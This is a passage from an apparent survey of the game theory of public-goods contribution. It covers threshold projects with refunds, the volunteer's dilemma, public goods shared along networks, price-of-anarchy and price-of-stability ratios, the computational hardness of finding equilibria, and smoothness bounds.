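The price of stability is 1, and so is the ratio of the optimum to the worst equilibrium that provides the light. Costs can't be misallocated here, because a unit of money costs everybody the same. But the players still disagree about the split, since player 1 may pay as little as 2 and receive all of the group's gain, or as much as 10 and receive none of it. The welfare sum can't rank these outcomes. The geometric mean can, but it ranks the first three splits equal to having no light, because somebody gains nothing in each of them.

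Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, since even player 1 would have to pay 12 for a light worth 10. Many outcomes in which players offer something but not enough are equilibria too. If each player offers 1, for instance, player 1 would have to raise that offer to 10 to get the light, and would gain nothing. All of these equilibria have a welfare of 0, so the price of anarchy is infinite. None of them would be an equilibrium if the light were worth 13 to player 1, who would then always be willing to pay whatever was missing.

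### How Bagnoli and Lipman rule out the failures

Bagnoli and Lipman argue that players would not settle on the equilibria without a light. To show this, they use a stricter notion, undominated perfect equilibrium, which requires an equilibrium to pass two tests.

The first step is to remove every dominated payment. A payment is dominated if some other payment never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. Paying 10 or more is dominated for player 1, because even a successful purchase then brings no gain. The same is true of paying 6 or more for player 2 and 4 or more for player 3. The second step is to find the trembling-hand perfect equilibria of the remaining game, where players can make mistakes but never by choosing a removed payment.

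In the equilibrium with payments of 3, 1 and 1, player 1's payment of 3 is not a best response when the other players make rare mistakes. If player 1 pays 3, the others must pay 9 between them to buy the light. Player 2 pays less than 6 and player 3 less than 4, so both must mistakenly pay much more than 1. If player 1 pays 8 instead, the others need to pay only 4, and one mistake is enough, such as player 2 paying 3. As mistakes become rarer, the chance of one mistake becomes ever larger relative to the chance of two. Paying 8 lowers player 1's gain from a successful purchase from 7 to 2, but the much higher chance of success outweighs this, and a failed attempt costs nothing because of the refund.

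The general proof follows the same steps. The player with the largest gap between value and payment raises their payment by the second-largest gap, which is 5 in the example. This increase makes up for any one mistake that the other players would otherwise have had to make. Whenever the values add up to more than the cost, the argument rules out every equilibrium in which the payments fall short.

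The first test is necessary because perfection alone isn't enough when players can pay any amount. Bagnoli and Lipman show this with an example in which a light costs 1 and two players each value it at 0.6. Suppose each player's most likely mistake is to pay the full 1. The other player then does best to pay nothing and hope for a free light, so it is a perfect equilibrium for neither to pay. But paying 1 for something worth 0.6 is an implausible mistake. Once such payments are ruled out, each player knows that the other will pay less than 0.6, so a payment of 0.4 or less can never be enough to fund the light. In the project with fixed contributions, no single player's mistake can fund the whole project, so perfection was enough there.

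All the efficient splits survive. In three of the splits in the table, (10, 2, 0), (4, 4, 4) and (2, 6, 4), at least one player pays their full value, which is dominated. These three survive because they are limits of equilibria in which those players pay slightly less.

Bagnoli and Lipman prove that the undominated perfect equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core, which is the set of outcomes where no group of players could use its own money to make some members better off and none worse off. Players 1 and 2, for instance, could buy the light themselves for a joint gain of 4, but they already gain at least that much together in every efficient split because they never pay more than 12 between them. Players 2 and 3 together value the light at only 10, so they would lose by buying it alone. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite over all pure equilibria and 1 over undominated perfect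 ones.

This is a strong result about efficiency, but the players still have to bargain over who pays, and the result doesn't explain how they agree on a split. If player 1 expects (4, 4, 4) and pays 4, while the others expect (10, 2, 0) and pay 2 and 0, the total is 6 and the light isn't provided. This can happen even though each payment belongs to an equilibrium that passes both tests. Bagnoli and Lipman note that their game is a simplified version of John Nash's demand game, in which bargainers each claim a share of a sum and get nothing if the claims are too large.

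### Refunds, information and mixed strategies

The argument depends on the refund. Without it, the efficient splits are still equilibria, but a player 1 who raised a payment from 0 to 8 in the hope of someone's mistake would almost always lose 8. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, note that giving nothing is then a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone is worse off. They predicted that a refund would encourage contributions, and their experiments supported this. The theorem still holds if the collector returns any excess, provided that paying one more unit never increases a player's own refund by more than one unit.

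Even with a refund, the project can fail if signing up takes a little effort. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, considers a town that will build a dike only if every resident agrees to help. If residents have to walk to the town hall to sign, for example, nobody signing is again a strict equilibrium. His remedy is to pay the people who signed if the project fails. Suppose an entrepreneur asks the three streetlight players for 7, 3 and 2, requires all three to sign, and promises 1 to each signatory if somebody refuses. Player 1 gets 3 by signing if the others sign and 1 if they don't, but always gets 0 by refusing. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so all three sign whatever they expect the others to do, and the entrepreneur never has to pay the 1.

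This is a much stronger guarantee than a price of stability of 1, which *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (2026) proves for a reward scheme when full contribution is optimal and has positive welfare. But Tabarrok's entrepreneur needs to know what the project is worth to people, and a monopolist would charge each person almost what it is worth to them. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to lower the price to each person's share of the cost.

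Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that the players know one another's values. If the players are slightly uncertain about these values, the game still has an equilibrium close to each efficient one. With more uncertainty, a player who contributes less saves money but raises the risk that the project will not be funded. Tabarrok's calculations suggest that the resulting loss can be large. In his example, values are private and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to produce, so it should always be provided. But an entrepreneur who maximizes profit sets terms under which a large group gets it only half the time.

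The players also need to know the threshold. When they do, an efficient equilibrium always exists. McBride (2003) finds that a small increase in uncertainty about the threshold raises participation if the good is very valuable and lowers it if the good is worth little. Suppose three players can each contribute at a cost of 4, and the project needs two contributors with probability 0.8, and one or three with probability 0.1 each. A second contributor then adds 0.8 to the chance of success instead of 1, and a third adds 0.1 instead of 0. If the project is worth 100 to each player, all three contribute, because the third contributor's expected benefit from contributing is 10, which exceeds the cost of 4. If the project is worth 4.5, even the second contributor's expected benefit is only 3.6, so nobody contributes. Two players would be willing to contribute if the threshold were certain to be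 two.

Bagnoli and Lipman consider only pure strategies, and if players randomise, the light can go unprovided. Suppose two players each value a light at 8, it costs 10, and each pays 7 with probability 0.2 and 3 otherwise. A player who pays 7 is sure to get the light and gains 1. A player who pays 3 gains 5 with probability 0.2, so the expected gain is also 1, and no other payment does better. This is an equilibrium without dominated payments, but the light is not provided 64% of the time, and expected welfare is 2, compared with 6 when each player pays 5.

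### Several units

Bagnoli and Lipman show that every equilibrium can be inefficient when the game is extended to several streetlights in the obvious way, by collecting money once and buying as many lights as it will pay for. In their example, two players each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Two lights are optimal, because the second costs 1.3 and is worth 1.4 to the pair. But if the players pay 2.3 in total, at least one of them pays more than 1. That player can pay 1 less and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7. The best equilibrium therefore has one light and a welfare of 1 instead of 1.1, so the price of stability is 1.1.

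A player who pays slightly too little for a single light loses the whole good, but when one collection funds several lights, that player may lose only the last one and may save more than it is worth to them. Bagnoli and Lipman restore the incentive to pay by collecting in rounds. The players pay for the first light before deciding whether to pay for the second, and collection stops as soon as a round brings in too little for another light. In the second round, each player can pay 0.65 for a light worth 0.7, and neither can pay less without losing it.

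This game also achieves exactly the core, but only under a more demanding notion of equilibrium, in which players repeatedly eliminate dominated payments and choose best responses to every pattern of rare mistakes instead of just one. This is because a player may now have reason to pay more than the first light is worth, since doing so can lead to a second. A player might therefore plausibly pay for the whole first light by mistake, and the hope that someone will do so can again support an equilibrium in which nobody pays.

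Bagnoli and Lipman conclude that the result also requires the units of the public good to be large relative to the smallest unit of money, which they consider the usual case. As the units of the good become smaller, the equilibrium outcomes approach the core of the economy in which any quantity is possible. But if the good is perfectly divisible and collection ends after a finite number of rounds, the players provide only as much as the player with the highest demand would have bought alone. A small cut in one player's payment then reduces the good only slightly, as in the smooth game with its single inefficient equilibrium.

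### Mixed equilibria in the volunteer's dilemma

In a volunteer's dilemma, every pure equilibrium has one volunteer, but identical players may have no way of deciding who it should be. If they can't tell one another apart or agree on roles, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which all of them volunteer with the same probability $p$. Suppose there are three players, the good is worth 10 to each, and volunteering costs 4. A volunteer gets 6 for certain. Anybody else gets 10 unless both of the others also stay out. The two choices must be equally good, so

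$$10\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]=6,$$

which gives $(1-p)^2=0.4$ and a $p$ of about 0.37. Nobody volunteers with probability $(1-p)^3$, or about 25%. Each player expects 6, so welfare is 18, compared with 26 in a pure equilibrium. Most of the difference of 8 is due to the missing good, which costs the group 7.6 on average. The other 0.4 arises because the players spend about 4.4 on volunteering on average, compared with 4 in a pure equilibrium.

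The mixed equilibrium is worse than a pure one because it gives every player 6, while a pure equilibrium gives the volunteer 6 and the other two players 10. The price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 1 here because the players are identical. Including the mixed equilibrium raises it to $26/18$, or about 1.44.

The mixed equilibrium becomes less reliable as the group grows. With $n$ players, value $v$ and cost $c$, the good is not provided with probability $(c/v)^{n/(n-1)}$. When $v = 10$ and $c = 4$, this is 16% for two players and approaches 40% in very large groups, while each player's expected payoff stays at 6. Experiments typically confirm that people volunteer less in larger groups but not that the groups fail more often, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, prove that if each player's cost is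 private, welfare per person always rises with group size, even though the probability of success may go up or down.

Mixing can reduce welfare more when the project needs more than one contributor. If it needs two of the same three players, contributing helps only when exactly one other player contributes. Without a refund, players are indifferent between contributing and not contributing if $10\cdot 2p(1-p)=4$, which gives a $p$ of about 0.28 or 0.72. Welfare is 2.3 at the lower $p$ and 15.7 at the higher, compared with 22 when exactly two players contribute. It is also an equilibrium for no player to contribute. With a refund, the only equilibrium in which all players contribute with the same probability strictly between 0 and 1 has $p=0.75$ and a welfare of 16.9. This fits Palfrey and Rosenthal's general finding that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund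 and more expected contributors.

In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study the best symmetric equilibrium without a refund when the project needs at least two contributors. As the group grows, each player's probability of contributing, the chance of success and the expected payoff all fall. If the cost is high enough, nobody contributes in this equilibrium once the group exceeds a certain size. With a value of 10, a cost of 4 and two contributors needed, nobody contributes in groups of eight or more. In a group of eight, it is still a pure equilibrium for two designated players to contribute, with a welfare of 72.

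All these comparisons favour the pure equilibria, but that depends on how volunteers' costs combine. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) studies a game in which volunteers split a fixed cost equally. Additional volunteers then add nothing to the total cost, so in the three-player example the mixed equilibrium fails only about 11% of the time and welfare rises to 23.2. The pure equilibria still have one volunteer and a welfare of 26, because a second volunteer would bear part of the cost and gain nothing.

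Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) go further in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Journal of Conflict Resolution) and let the cost of volunteering fall exponentially with the number of volunteers. They find that the mixed equilibrium can then be more efficient than the pure one for some parameter values. Suppose three players each gain 10 from the good, and volunteering costs 4 for a lone volunteer, 1 each for two and 0.25 each for three. Welfare is highest, at 29.25, if everybody volunteers, but this is not an equilibrium because any one player could stay out and still enjoy the good. In every pure equilibrium one player volunteers and welfare is 26. In the mixed equilibrium each player volunteers with a probability of about 0.7, the good is missing less than 3% of the time, and welfare is 27.3.

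With these values and three players, the reversal requires each additional volunteer to cut the cost per person to about a third or less of its previous level. If each one only halved the cost, welfare in the mixed equilibrium would be 23.6, again below the 26 of a pure equilibrium. Amir and colleagues also find that the chance of success can rise with the number of players if the cost of volunteering is low enough. They think this better fits some political and military conflicts, where a larger group weakens each member's incentive to act but still makes action more likely.

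## Public goods shared along a network

A streetlight lights only the houses near it, and a company's research may help only its partners. Who contributes then depends on who is close to whom. In the row of three households, one lamp in the middle lit all three houses, and so did two lamps at the ends.

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, gave economists the standard model of this situation. Links join some pairs of players, called neighbours. Player $i$ chooses an effort $x_i \ge 0$ at a cost of $c$ per unit, and benefits equally from their own effort and that of their neighbours $N_i$:

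$$u_i = b\Big(x_i+\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j\Big)-c\,x_i .$$

The benefit $b$ rises with effort, but each further unit adds less. A player without neighbours would stop at the effort $e^*$ where the marginal benefit equals the cost, $b'(e^*)=c$. A player whose neighbours already supply part of $e^*$ supplies the rest, and a player whose neighbours supply $e^*$ or more gives nothing. In equilibrium, the efforts of each contributor and their neighbours add up to exactly $e^*$, and the neighbours of each non-contributor supply at least $e^*$.

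Bramoullé and Kranton distinguish three types of equilibrium. In a specialised equilibrium, every player gives either $e^*$ or nothing. In a distributed equilibrium, every player gives something. Any other equilibrium is a hybrid. Suppose effort is measured so that $e^*=1$. Any split of one unit between two linked players is then an equilibrium. For example, contributions of 1 and 0 are specialised, and contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 are distributed. Four players in a row can give 0.3, 0.7, 0 and 1, which is a hybrid. The first two give exactly 1 between them, the third, whose neighbours give 1.7 in total, gives nothing, and the fourth, whose only neighbour gives nothing, gives 1.

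### Contributors who are not neighbours

An independent set is a set of players no two of whom are neighbours. It is maximal if nobody else could join it, which means that every player outside has at least one neighbour inside. A set of players can be the contributors in a specialised equilibrium if and only if it is a maximal independent set.

No two contributors can be neighbours, because each would already get $e^*$ from the other and would do better to give nothing. Every non-contributor must have a contributing neighbour, because a player with nothing nearby would want to give $e^*$. The contributors therefore form a maximal independent set. Conversely, suppose the members of any maximal independent set give $e^*$ each and everyone else gives nothing. Members get nothing from their neighbours, so their best response is to give $e^*$. Everyone else gets at least $e^*$ from their neighbours,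 so their best response is to give nothing.

Goyal (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Networks*, finds such a set in any network by going through the players in any order and adding each one who has no neighbour already in the set. Every network therefore has a specialised equilibrium. Goyal stresses how unequal the result is, since identical players get different payoffs only because of their positions in the network. A contributor gets $b(e^*)-ce^*$, while a free rider gets at least $b(e^*)$.

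A different order can produce a different set. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, note that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players. Suppose a central player has ten neighbours, each of whom has one further neighbour. If the centre gives nothing, exactly one member of each of the ten outer pairs contributes, and at least one of these contributors must be a neighbour of the centre. This gives 1,023 specialised equilibria, and one more in which the centre contributes brings the total for this 21-player network to 1,024.

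### The star

In a star, one central player is linked to several leaves, who have no links to one another. With four leaves, the only equilibria correspond to the two maximal independent sets, the centre alone and the four leaves together. If the centre gave an amount between 0 and 1, each leaf would make up the difference to 1. The centre would then receive four times that difference from its neighbours and would want to give less.

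In a star with four leaves, suppose a total effort of $y$ by a player and their neighbours is worth $8\ln(1+y)$ to that player. Each unit of effort costs 4, so players contribute only until this total reaches $e^*=1$. If the centre contributes, every player has a total of 1, the group spends 4, and welfare is 23.7. If the leaves contribute, the group spends 16. The extra 12 only raises the centre's total from 1 to 4, which is worth 7.3, so welfare is 19.1.

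The group is better off when the centre contributes than when the leaves do, whatever the exact shape of the benefit function. At one unit, the marginal benefit has already fallen to the cost of 4, so three more units are worth less to the centre than the 12 they cost. The group's loss when the leaves contribute depends on the value of those extra units, which the table varies while keeping the value of the first unit fixed.

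| Value of effort beyond the first unit | Welfare if the centre contributes | Welfare if the leaves contribute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 23.7 | 11.7 | 2.02 |
| As given by $8\ln(1+y)$ | 23.7 | 19.1 | 1.25 |
| Almost its cost | 23.7 | 23.7 | 1.00 |

Neither equilibrium is optimal because, as in the smooth model without a network, contributors ignore the benefit to others. A unit from the centre benefits five players, so with the logarithmic benefit the centre should supply 9 units, which gives a welfare of 56.1. The price of stability is 2.36 and the price of anarchy is 2.94. For the same reason, no equilibrium is optimal in a network with at least one link.

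The better equilibrium in the star is also fragile. Suppose the centre cuts its effort from 1 to 0.95. Each leaf responds by giving 0.05, for a total of 0.2, so the centre cuts its effort to 0.8. The leaves then give 0.2 each, the centre drops to 0.2, the leaves go up to 0.8, and the centre stops contributing. The players end up in the worse equilibrium, which survives a similar disturbance. If each leaf cuts its effort to 0.9, the leaves still give 3.6 in total, so the centre gives nothing and the leaves go back to 1. Bramoullé and Kranton proved that an equilibrium survives small disturbances of this kind only if it is specialised and every free rider has at least two contributing neighbours. Their test applies a single disturbance, whereas in theories of long-run play the players keep making random mistakes. It also doesn't show what people do in network experiments.

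The equilibrium with a contributing centre also depends on perfect sharing. Suppose a neighbour's unit counts for only 0.9 of one's own. If the centre gives 1, each leaf wants to add 0.1, so the centre cuts back, and the adjustment again ends with the leaves contributing. That outcome is the only equilibrium whenever a neighbour's unit counts for at least 0.25 but less than 1 of one's own. Even a tiny loss in sharing therefore raises the price of stability from 2.36 to about 2.94.

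Imperfect sharing can make the equilibrium unique in other networks too. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, found that the equilibrium conditions depend on the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. If a neighbour's unit counts for $\delta$, the equilibrium is unique whenever the absolute value of this eigenvalue is below $1/\delta$. This absolute value tends to be large when the players fall into two groups with many links between the groups and few within them. For example, if there are two groups of three and each player's neighbours are the three players in the other group, the eigenvalue is −3. The equilibrium is then unique if $\delta$ is below 1/3, and each player gives $1/(1+3\delta)$. Above 1/3 there are two more equilibria, in each of which only one group gives. The condition is sufficient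 but not always necessary. In the star the eigenvalue is −2, which guarantees uniqueness only for $\delta$ below 1/2, although the equilibrium is unique for every $\delta$ below 1.

In their original paper, Bramoullé and Kranton found that a new link can lower welfare, because it improves access to the good but weakens the incentive to contribute. Two separate stars like the one above, with both centres contributing, have a total welfare of 47.5. If a link joins the two centres, they can't both contribute 1 in equilibrium, because each would have access to 2. In the best remaining equilibrium, one centre stops contributing, its four leaves take over, and welfare falls to 44.2.

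### Which equilibrium is best

In the star, the cheapest equilibrium was always the best. In other networks, the ranking depends on how much effort beyond $e^*$ is worth. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, study this with a measure of concavity that Bramoullé and Kranton had defined. For $n$ players it is

$$\sigma=\frac{b(ne^*)-b(e^*)}{c\,e^*(n-1)},$$

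the average value of a unit between $e^*$ and $ne^*$ as a fraction of its cost. It lies between 0 and 1, because extra effort is always worth something but less than it costs. For the star with the logarithmic benefit, $\sigma$ is 0.55. Pandit and Kulkarni keep $b(e^*)$ and $b'(e^*)$ fixed while they vary $\sigma$, so the equilibria stay the same and only their welfare changes.

As $\sigma$ approaches 0, effort beyond $e^*$ becomes worthless and every player's benefit is close to $b(e^*)$. Welfare then approaches

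$$n\,b(e^*)-c\sum_i x_i ,$$

and the best equilibrium is the one with the least total effort. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, a further unit is worth almost $c$ to everyone who has access to it. The value to the contributor cancels the cost, which leaves a gain of about $c$ for each neighbour. Welfare therefore approaches

$$n\big(b(e^*)-ce^*\big)+c\sum_i d_i x_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of player $i$'s neighbours. The best equilibrium is now the one that gives the most effort to well-connected players.

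Pandit and Kulkarni (2018) prove that in every network a specialised equilibrium attains the highest equilibrium welfare as $\sigma$ approaches 1. Its contributors are the independent set whose members have the most links in total, which need not be the set with the most members. For forests, which are networks without cycles, such as stars and rows, they prove that as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the best equilibrium is the specialised one with the fewest contributors, who form the smallest maximal independent set. They call the first equilibrium "influential" and the second "frugal".

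In a row of six households, the best equilibrium depends on the value of a second unit. In the frugal equilibrium, households 2 and 5 contribute at a total cost of 8, and every household has exactly 1 unit nearby. In the influential equilibrium, households 1, 3 and 5 contribute at a total cost of 12, and households 2 and 4 each have 2 units nearby. These three contributors have five links in total, compared with four for households 2 and 5. The extra contributor raises welfare if a second unit is worth more than 2, half the cost of a contribution, to each of the two households that receive it. With the logarithmic benefit, a second unit is worth 3.2, so welfare is 27.8 in the influential equilibrium and 25.3 in the frugal one.

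On networks with cycles, spreading the effort can cost less than any specialised arrangement. If four players stand in a ring, two opposite players contribute in a specialised equilibrium, at a total cost of 8. In the distributed equilibrium, everybody gives 1/3, so each player's own effort and that of their neighbours add up to exactly 1, and the total cost is 5.3. Pandit and Kulkarni prove that a distributed equilibrium, if one exists, never costs more than a specialised one. Take any maximal independent set $S$ and, for each of its members, add up the member's own effort and that of its neighbours in the distributed equilibrium. This gives $e^*$ for each member, so the sum over $S$ is $|S|e^*$. The sum counts every player's effort at least once, because each player is either in $S$ or next to one of its members. Total effort is therefore at most $|S|e^*$, which is the total in the specialised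 equilibrium where $S$ contributes.

An equilibrium with a lower cost doesn't always have higher welfare. Every player in a distributed equilibrium has exactly $e^*$ nearby, so its welfare does not depend on $\sigma$, while some players in a specialised equilibrium may have more than $e^*$ nearby. When extra effort is almost worthless, even the worst distributed equilibrium is at least as good as the best specialised one. In the ring, the specialised equilibria have higher welfare once a second unit is worth more than a third of its cost. With the logarithmic benefit, their welfare is 20.7, compared with 16.8 when everyone shares the work.

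If every player has the same number of neighbours $d$, as in the ring, an equal split with $e^*/(d+1)$ each has the lowest total effort of any equilibrium. A connected forest with more than two players has no distributed equilibrium. A contributor in a forest either gives $e^*$ or shares that amount with exactly one neighbour, so splitting the work never reduces the minimum total effort. In some forests all equilibria have the same total effort. In the row of four, for example, it is 2 in every equilibrium, including the hybrid with efforts of 0.3, 0.7, 0 and 1. If the second player gave the whole unit instead of sharing it with the first, total effort would not change, but the third player would have 2 nearby instead of 1.7. Pandit and Kulkarni show that the best equilibria in such forests are always specialised, whatever the value of $\sigma$. For other networks they give no general ranking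 between the two limits. They compare equilibria only with one another, so the best one may still be far from the optimum, as in the star.

### One-way links and limited sharing

Links may work in only one direction, and a contributor may be able to serve only some of their neighbours. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a streaming account that its owner can share with a few friends, and a driver with a few empty seats. In its model, each player chooses whether to buy a good. A buyer pays $c$, which is between 0 and 1, and chooses $k$ of the players within reach to share it with, or all of them if there are fewer than $k$. A player who neither buys nor receives a share loses 1.

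Since players would rather buy the good than go without it, everybody has access to it in a pure equilibrium. Waste arises only when more players buy than necessary. Deligkas and colleagues therefore divide the number of buyers in an equilibrium by the smallest number who could supply everybody, so their price of anarchy and price of stability are cost ratios.

The price of anarchy is $k+1$. It can't be higher, because a buyer supplies at most $k+1$ players, including themselves, so $n$ players need at least $n/(k+1)$ buyers, and an equilibrium has at most $n$. For example, suppose there are 12 players who can all reach one another, and each buyer can share with two others. Four buyers are enough to supply everyone, but it is also an equilibrium for ten players to buy and all share with the same two. No buyer receives a share from anyone else, so any buyer who stopped would lose access. The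 cost ratio is 2.5, and it approaches 3 as the group grows. If access is worth 1 to each player and $c=0.5$, welfare is 7 in this equilibrium and 10 at the optimum, a welfare ratio of 1.43.

When each player can share with at most $k$ others, even the best pure equilibrium can have about $k$ times as many buyers as needed. Suppose the players form a tree with an odd number of levels, and each player above the lowest level can share only with two players on the next level down. The player at the top has to buy because nobody can share with them. The players on the second level get a share and don't buy, so those on the third level have to buy, and so on down the tree. With five levels, the only equilibrium has $1+4+16=21$ buyers. Everyone would still have the good if only the first, second and fourth levels bought, which takes $1+2+8=11$ buyers. The ratio is 1.91, and it approaches 2 as the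 tree gets taller.

Deligkas and colleagues prove that the price of stability lies between $k$ and $k+\frac{1}{k+1}$, or between 2 and 2.33 for $k=2$. Their proof of the upper bound has two cases. If the best equilibrium has enough non-buyers, its number of buyers is close enough to the general minimum of $n/(k+1)$ for the bound to hold. If it has very few non-buyers, most buyers must be unable to supply one another, because otherwise one could share with another, who could then stop buying, giving a better equilibrium. The optimum must then also have many buyers. The researchers conjecture that the exact value is $k$ and have proved this for $k=1$, where the best pure equilibrium is optimal.

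Both ratios apply only to networks that have a pure equilibrium, and some have none. Suppose three players, X, Y and Z, stand in a circle, where X can share only with Y, Y only with Z, and Z only with X. At least one of them must buy in a pure equilibrium. If X buys, Y gets the good from X and doesn't buy. Z then gets nothing from Y and has to buy, but X now gets the good from Z and would do better not to buy. The same reasoning applies if Y or Z buys. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each player buying with probability $1-c$.

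The problem arises because the good is indivisible. In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, where effort is divisible, the same three players have an equilibrium in which each gives half of $e^*$. A circle of four has a pure equilibrium even with an indivisible good, since two players who are not neighbors can buy it. Deligkas and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if the one-way links contain no cycle, or if the players can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. When links work in both directions, a pure equilibrium always exists, with or without a limit on sharing.

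Mixed equilibria always exist, but across all networks the best one can cost up to nearly $k+1$ times the optimum. In the networks used to show this, every player randomises in every equilibrium and has an expected cost of $c$, the price of buying the good.

### The difficulty of finding good equilibria

The price of stability is useful if someone can identify the best equilibrium and recommend it. On a network, finding the best equilibrium may be much harder than finding one at all. In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, Goyal's procedure finds an equilibrium in one pass through the players. Finding the best one near the two limits of $\sigma$ requires solving harder problems, such as finding the independent set with the most links. This problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of players. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a small street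 may pose no difficulty. In a forest, too, a computer can quickly find the influential and frugal equilibria by working inwards from the ends.

With one-way links and an indivisible good, it can be hard to tell whether a pure equilibrium exists. If sharing is unlimited, the buyers must form a kernel, a set of players who can't share with one another but can together supply everybody else. Deciding whether a network has a kernel is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Deligkas and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-complete if each buyer can share with only one player. That case becomes easy if every player can reach every other along a chain of links, but this condition doesn't help if buyers can share with two or more.

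For $k\ge2$, the proof turns a known hard problem into a network. Given many committees of three people, the problem is to choose $r$ people so that every committee has at least one of them as a member. In the network, each committee becomes a player who has to buy. This player shares with $k-1$ players who depend on it, which leaves one share for a member of the committee. A member who receives a share doesn't buy. The network also has other players whom only the members can supply, just enough of them that all but $r$ members have to buy. An equilibrium therefore exists only if the committee players can give their remaining shares to at most $r$ people, who then include a member of every committee. An efficient test for equilibrium would also solve the committee problem.

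Allowing randomisation guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one can still be hard. When each buyer can share with only one player, Deligkas and colleagues find a mixed equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the network. When buyers can share with two or more, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case.

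Differences between players can create similar difficulties even when links work both ways. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, can each contribute at a cost of 4. A gets 10 only if both contribute, while B gets 10 if either does. A wants to contribute exactly when B does, and B exactly when A doesn't, so no pure equilibrium exists. In larger networks, many such conflicts can overlap. As Deligkas and colleagues report, Yu and co-authors proved in 2020 that finding a pure equilibrium is NP-hard in a game where players either contribute or don't and may differ from one another. Gilboa and Nisan showed in 2022 that even if all players follow the same rule about how many contributing neighbours make it worthwhile to contribute, deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which anybody contributes can be NP-complete. Yang and Wang found efficient methods for networks that are close to being trees.

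## Bounds proved for whole classes of contribution games

Most of the ratios so far came from listing the equilibria of one game and comparing them with its optimum. That is impossible for a class with infinitely many games, and impractical for a large network where even one equilibrium may be hard to find. Theorists instead look for an inequality that holds for every game in the class and bounds the ratio without finding the equilibria.

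### Smoothness

In an equilibrium $s$, no player gains by switching alone to the action they would take at the optimum $s^*$. Write $u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})$ for player $i$'s payoff after such a switch, while everybody else still plays $s$. Adding up over all players gives

$$W(s)=\sum_i u_i(s)\;\ge\;\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i}).$$

The right-hand side adds up separate switches, each by one player while the others stay put. If those switches would pay well whenever the optimum is much better than $s$, then a bad outcome can't be an equilibrium. Roughgarden calls a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if every pair of outcomes $s$ and $s^*$ satisfies

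$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda\,W(s^*)-\mu\,W(s).$$

At an equilibrium the two inequalities combine to $W(s)\ge\lambda W^*-\mu W(s)$. Therefore $(1+\mu)W(s)\ge\lambda W^*$, and the price of anarchy is at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$.

Roughgarden applies this to valid utility games, which Adrian Vetta introduced. In these games a contribution never reduces the total value, and it adds less the more the others have already contributed. Each player's payoff is at least what their own contribution adds, and the payoffs together don't exceed the total value, which is the measure of welfare here. The smoothness proof starts from any outcome $s$ and adds the players' optimal contributions one after another. Together these raise the value by at least $W^*-W(s)$. Because of diminishing returns, each contribution would have added at least as much if its owner had been the only player to switch,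 and the owner's payoff after that switch is at least the amount added. So the inequality holds with $\lambda=\mu=1$, and the price of anarchy is at most 2.

An example with two volunteers comes close to this bound. Player 1 can repair a roof, worth 10, or a fence, worth 9.9. Player 2 can repair the same roof or plant flowers, worth 0.1. A second person on the roof adds nothing, and each player's payoff is the value their work adds. If player 1 repairs the roof and player 2 plants flowers, neither gains by switching, and welfare is 10.1. At the optimum, player 1 repairs the fence and player 2 repairs the roof, and welfare is 19.9. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is therefore 1.97.

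Since the smoothness inequality covers every outcome, the bound also applies when players never settle on a pure equilibrium. Roughgarden proves that it holds for mixed equilibria and for the average welfare of long repeated play in which no player would have done noticeably better by sticking to one fixed action. Simple learning rules produce such play. The bound weakens only gradually when players fall slightly short of their best responses. If every player gets at least 90% of what their best switch would bring, the ratio in a valid utility game is at most 2.11.

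Because of this generality, a smoothness argument can't prove a bound that holds only for pure equilibria. For example, when players choose among parallel links with linearly rising delays, the total delay in any pure equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, but smoothness can't prove this bound because mixed equilibria can exceed it.

### Why the method fails for threshold projects

In the three-player project, let $s$ be the outcome without contributors and $s^*$ the optimum, where A and B contribute. If A switches alone, A gets −2. If B switches alone, B gets −4. C does nothing in either outcome and gets 0. Smoothness would require

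$$-2-4+0\;\ge\;24\lambda-\mu\cdot 0,$$

which is false for every positive $\lambda$. No bound can follow, as one would expect for a game whose price of anarchy is infinite. But the method can't recover the ratio of 1.26 among equilibria that provide the project either, because the inequality has to hold at the outcome without contributors too.

The difficulty is that contributions to a threshold project reinforce one another, whereas in a valid utility game they partly replace one another. Roughgarden describes a similar problem in games where players build links to form a network. A player who switches alone to their links in the optimal network may leave the network disconnected, at infinite cost. Researchers have still bounded the inefficiency of pure equilibria in such games by considering a switch based on the equilibrium instead of the optimum.

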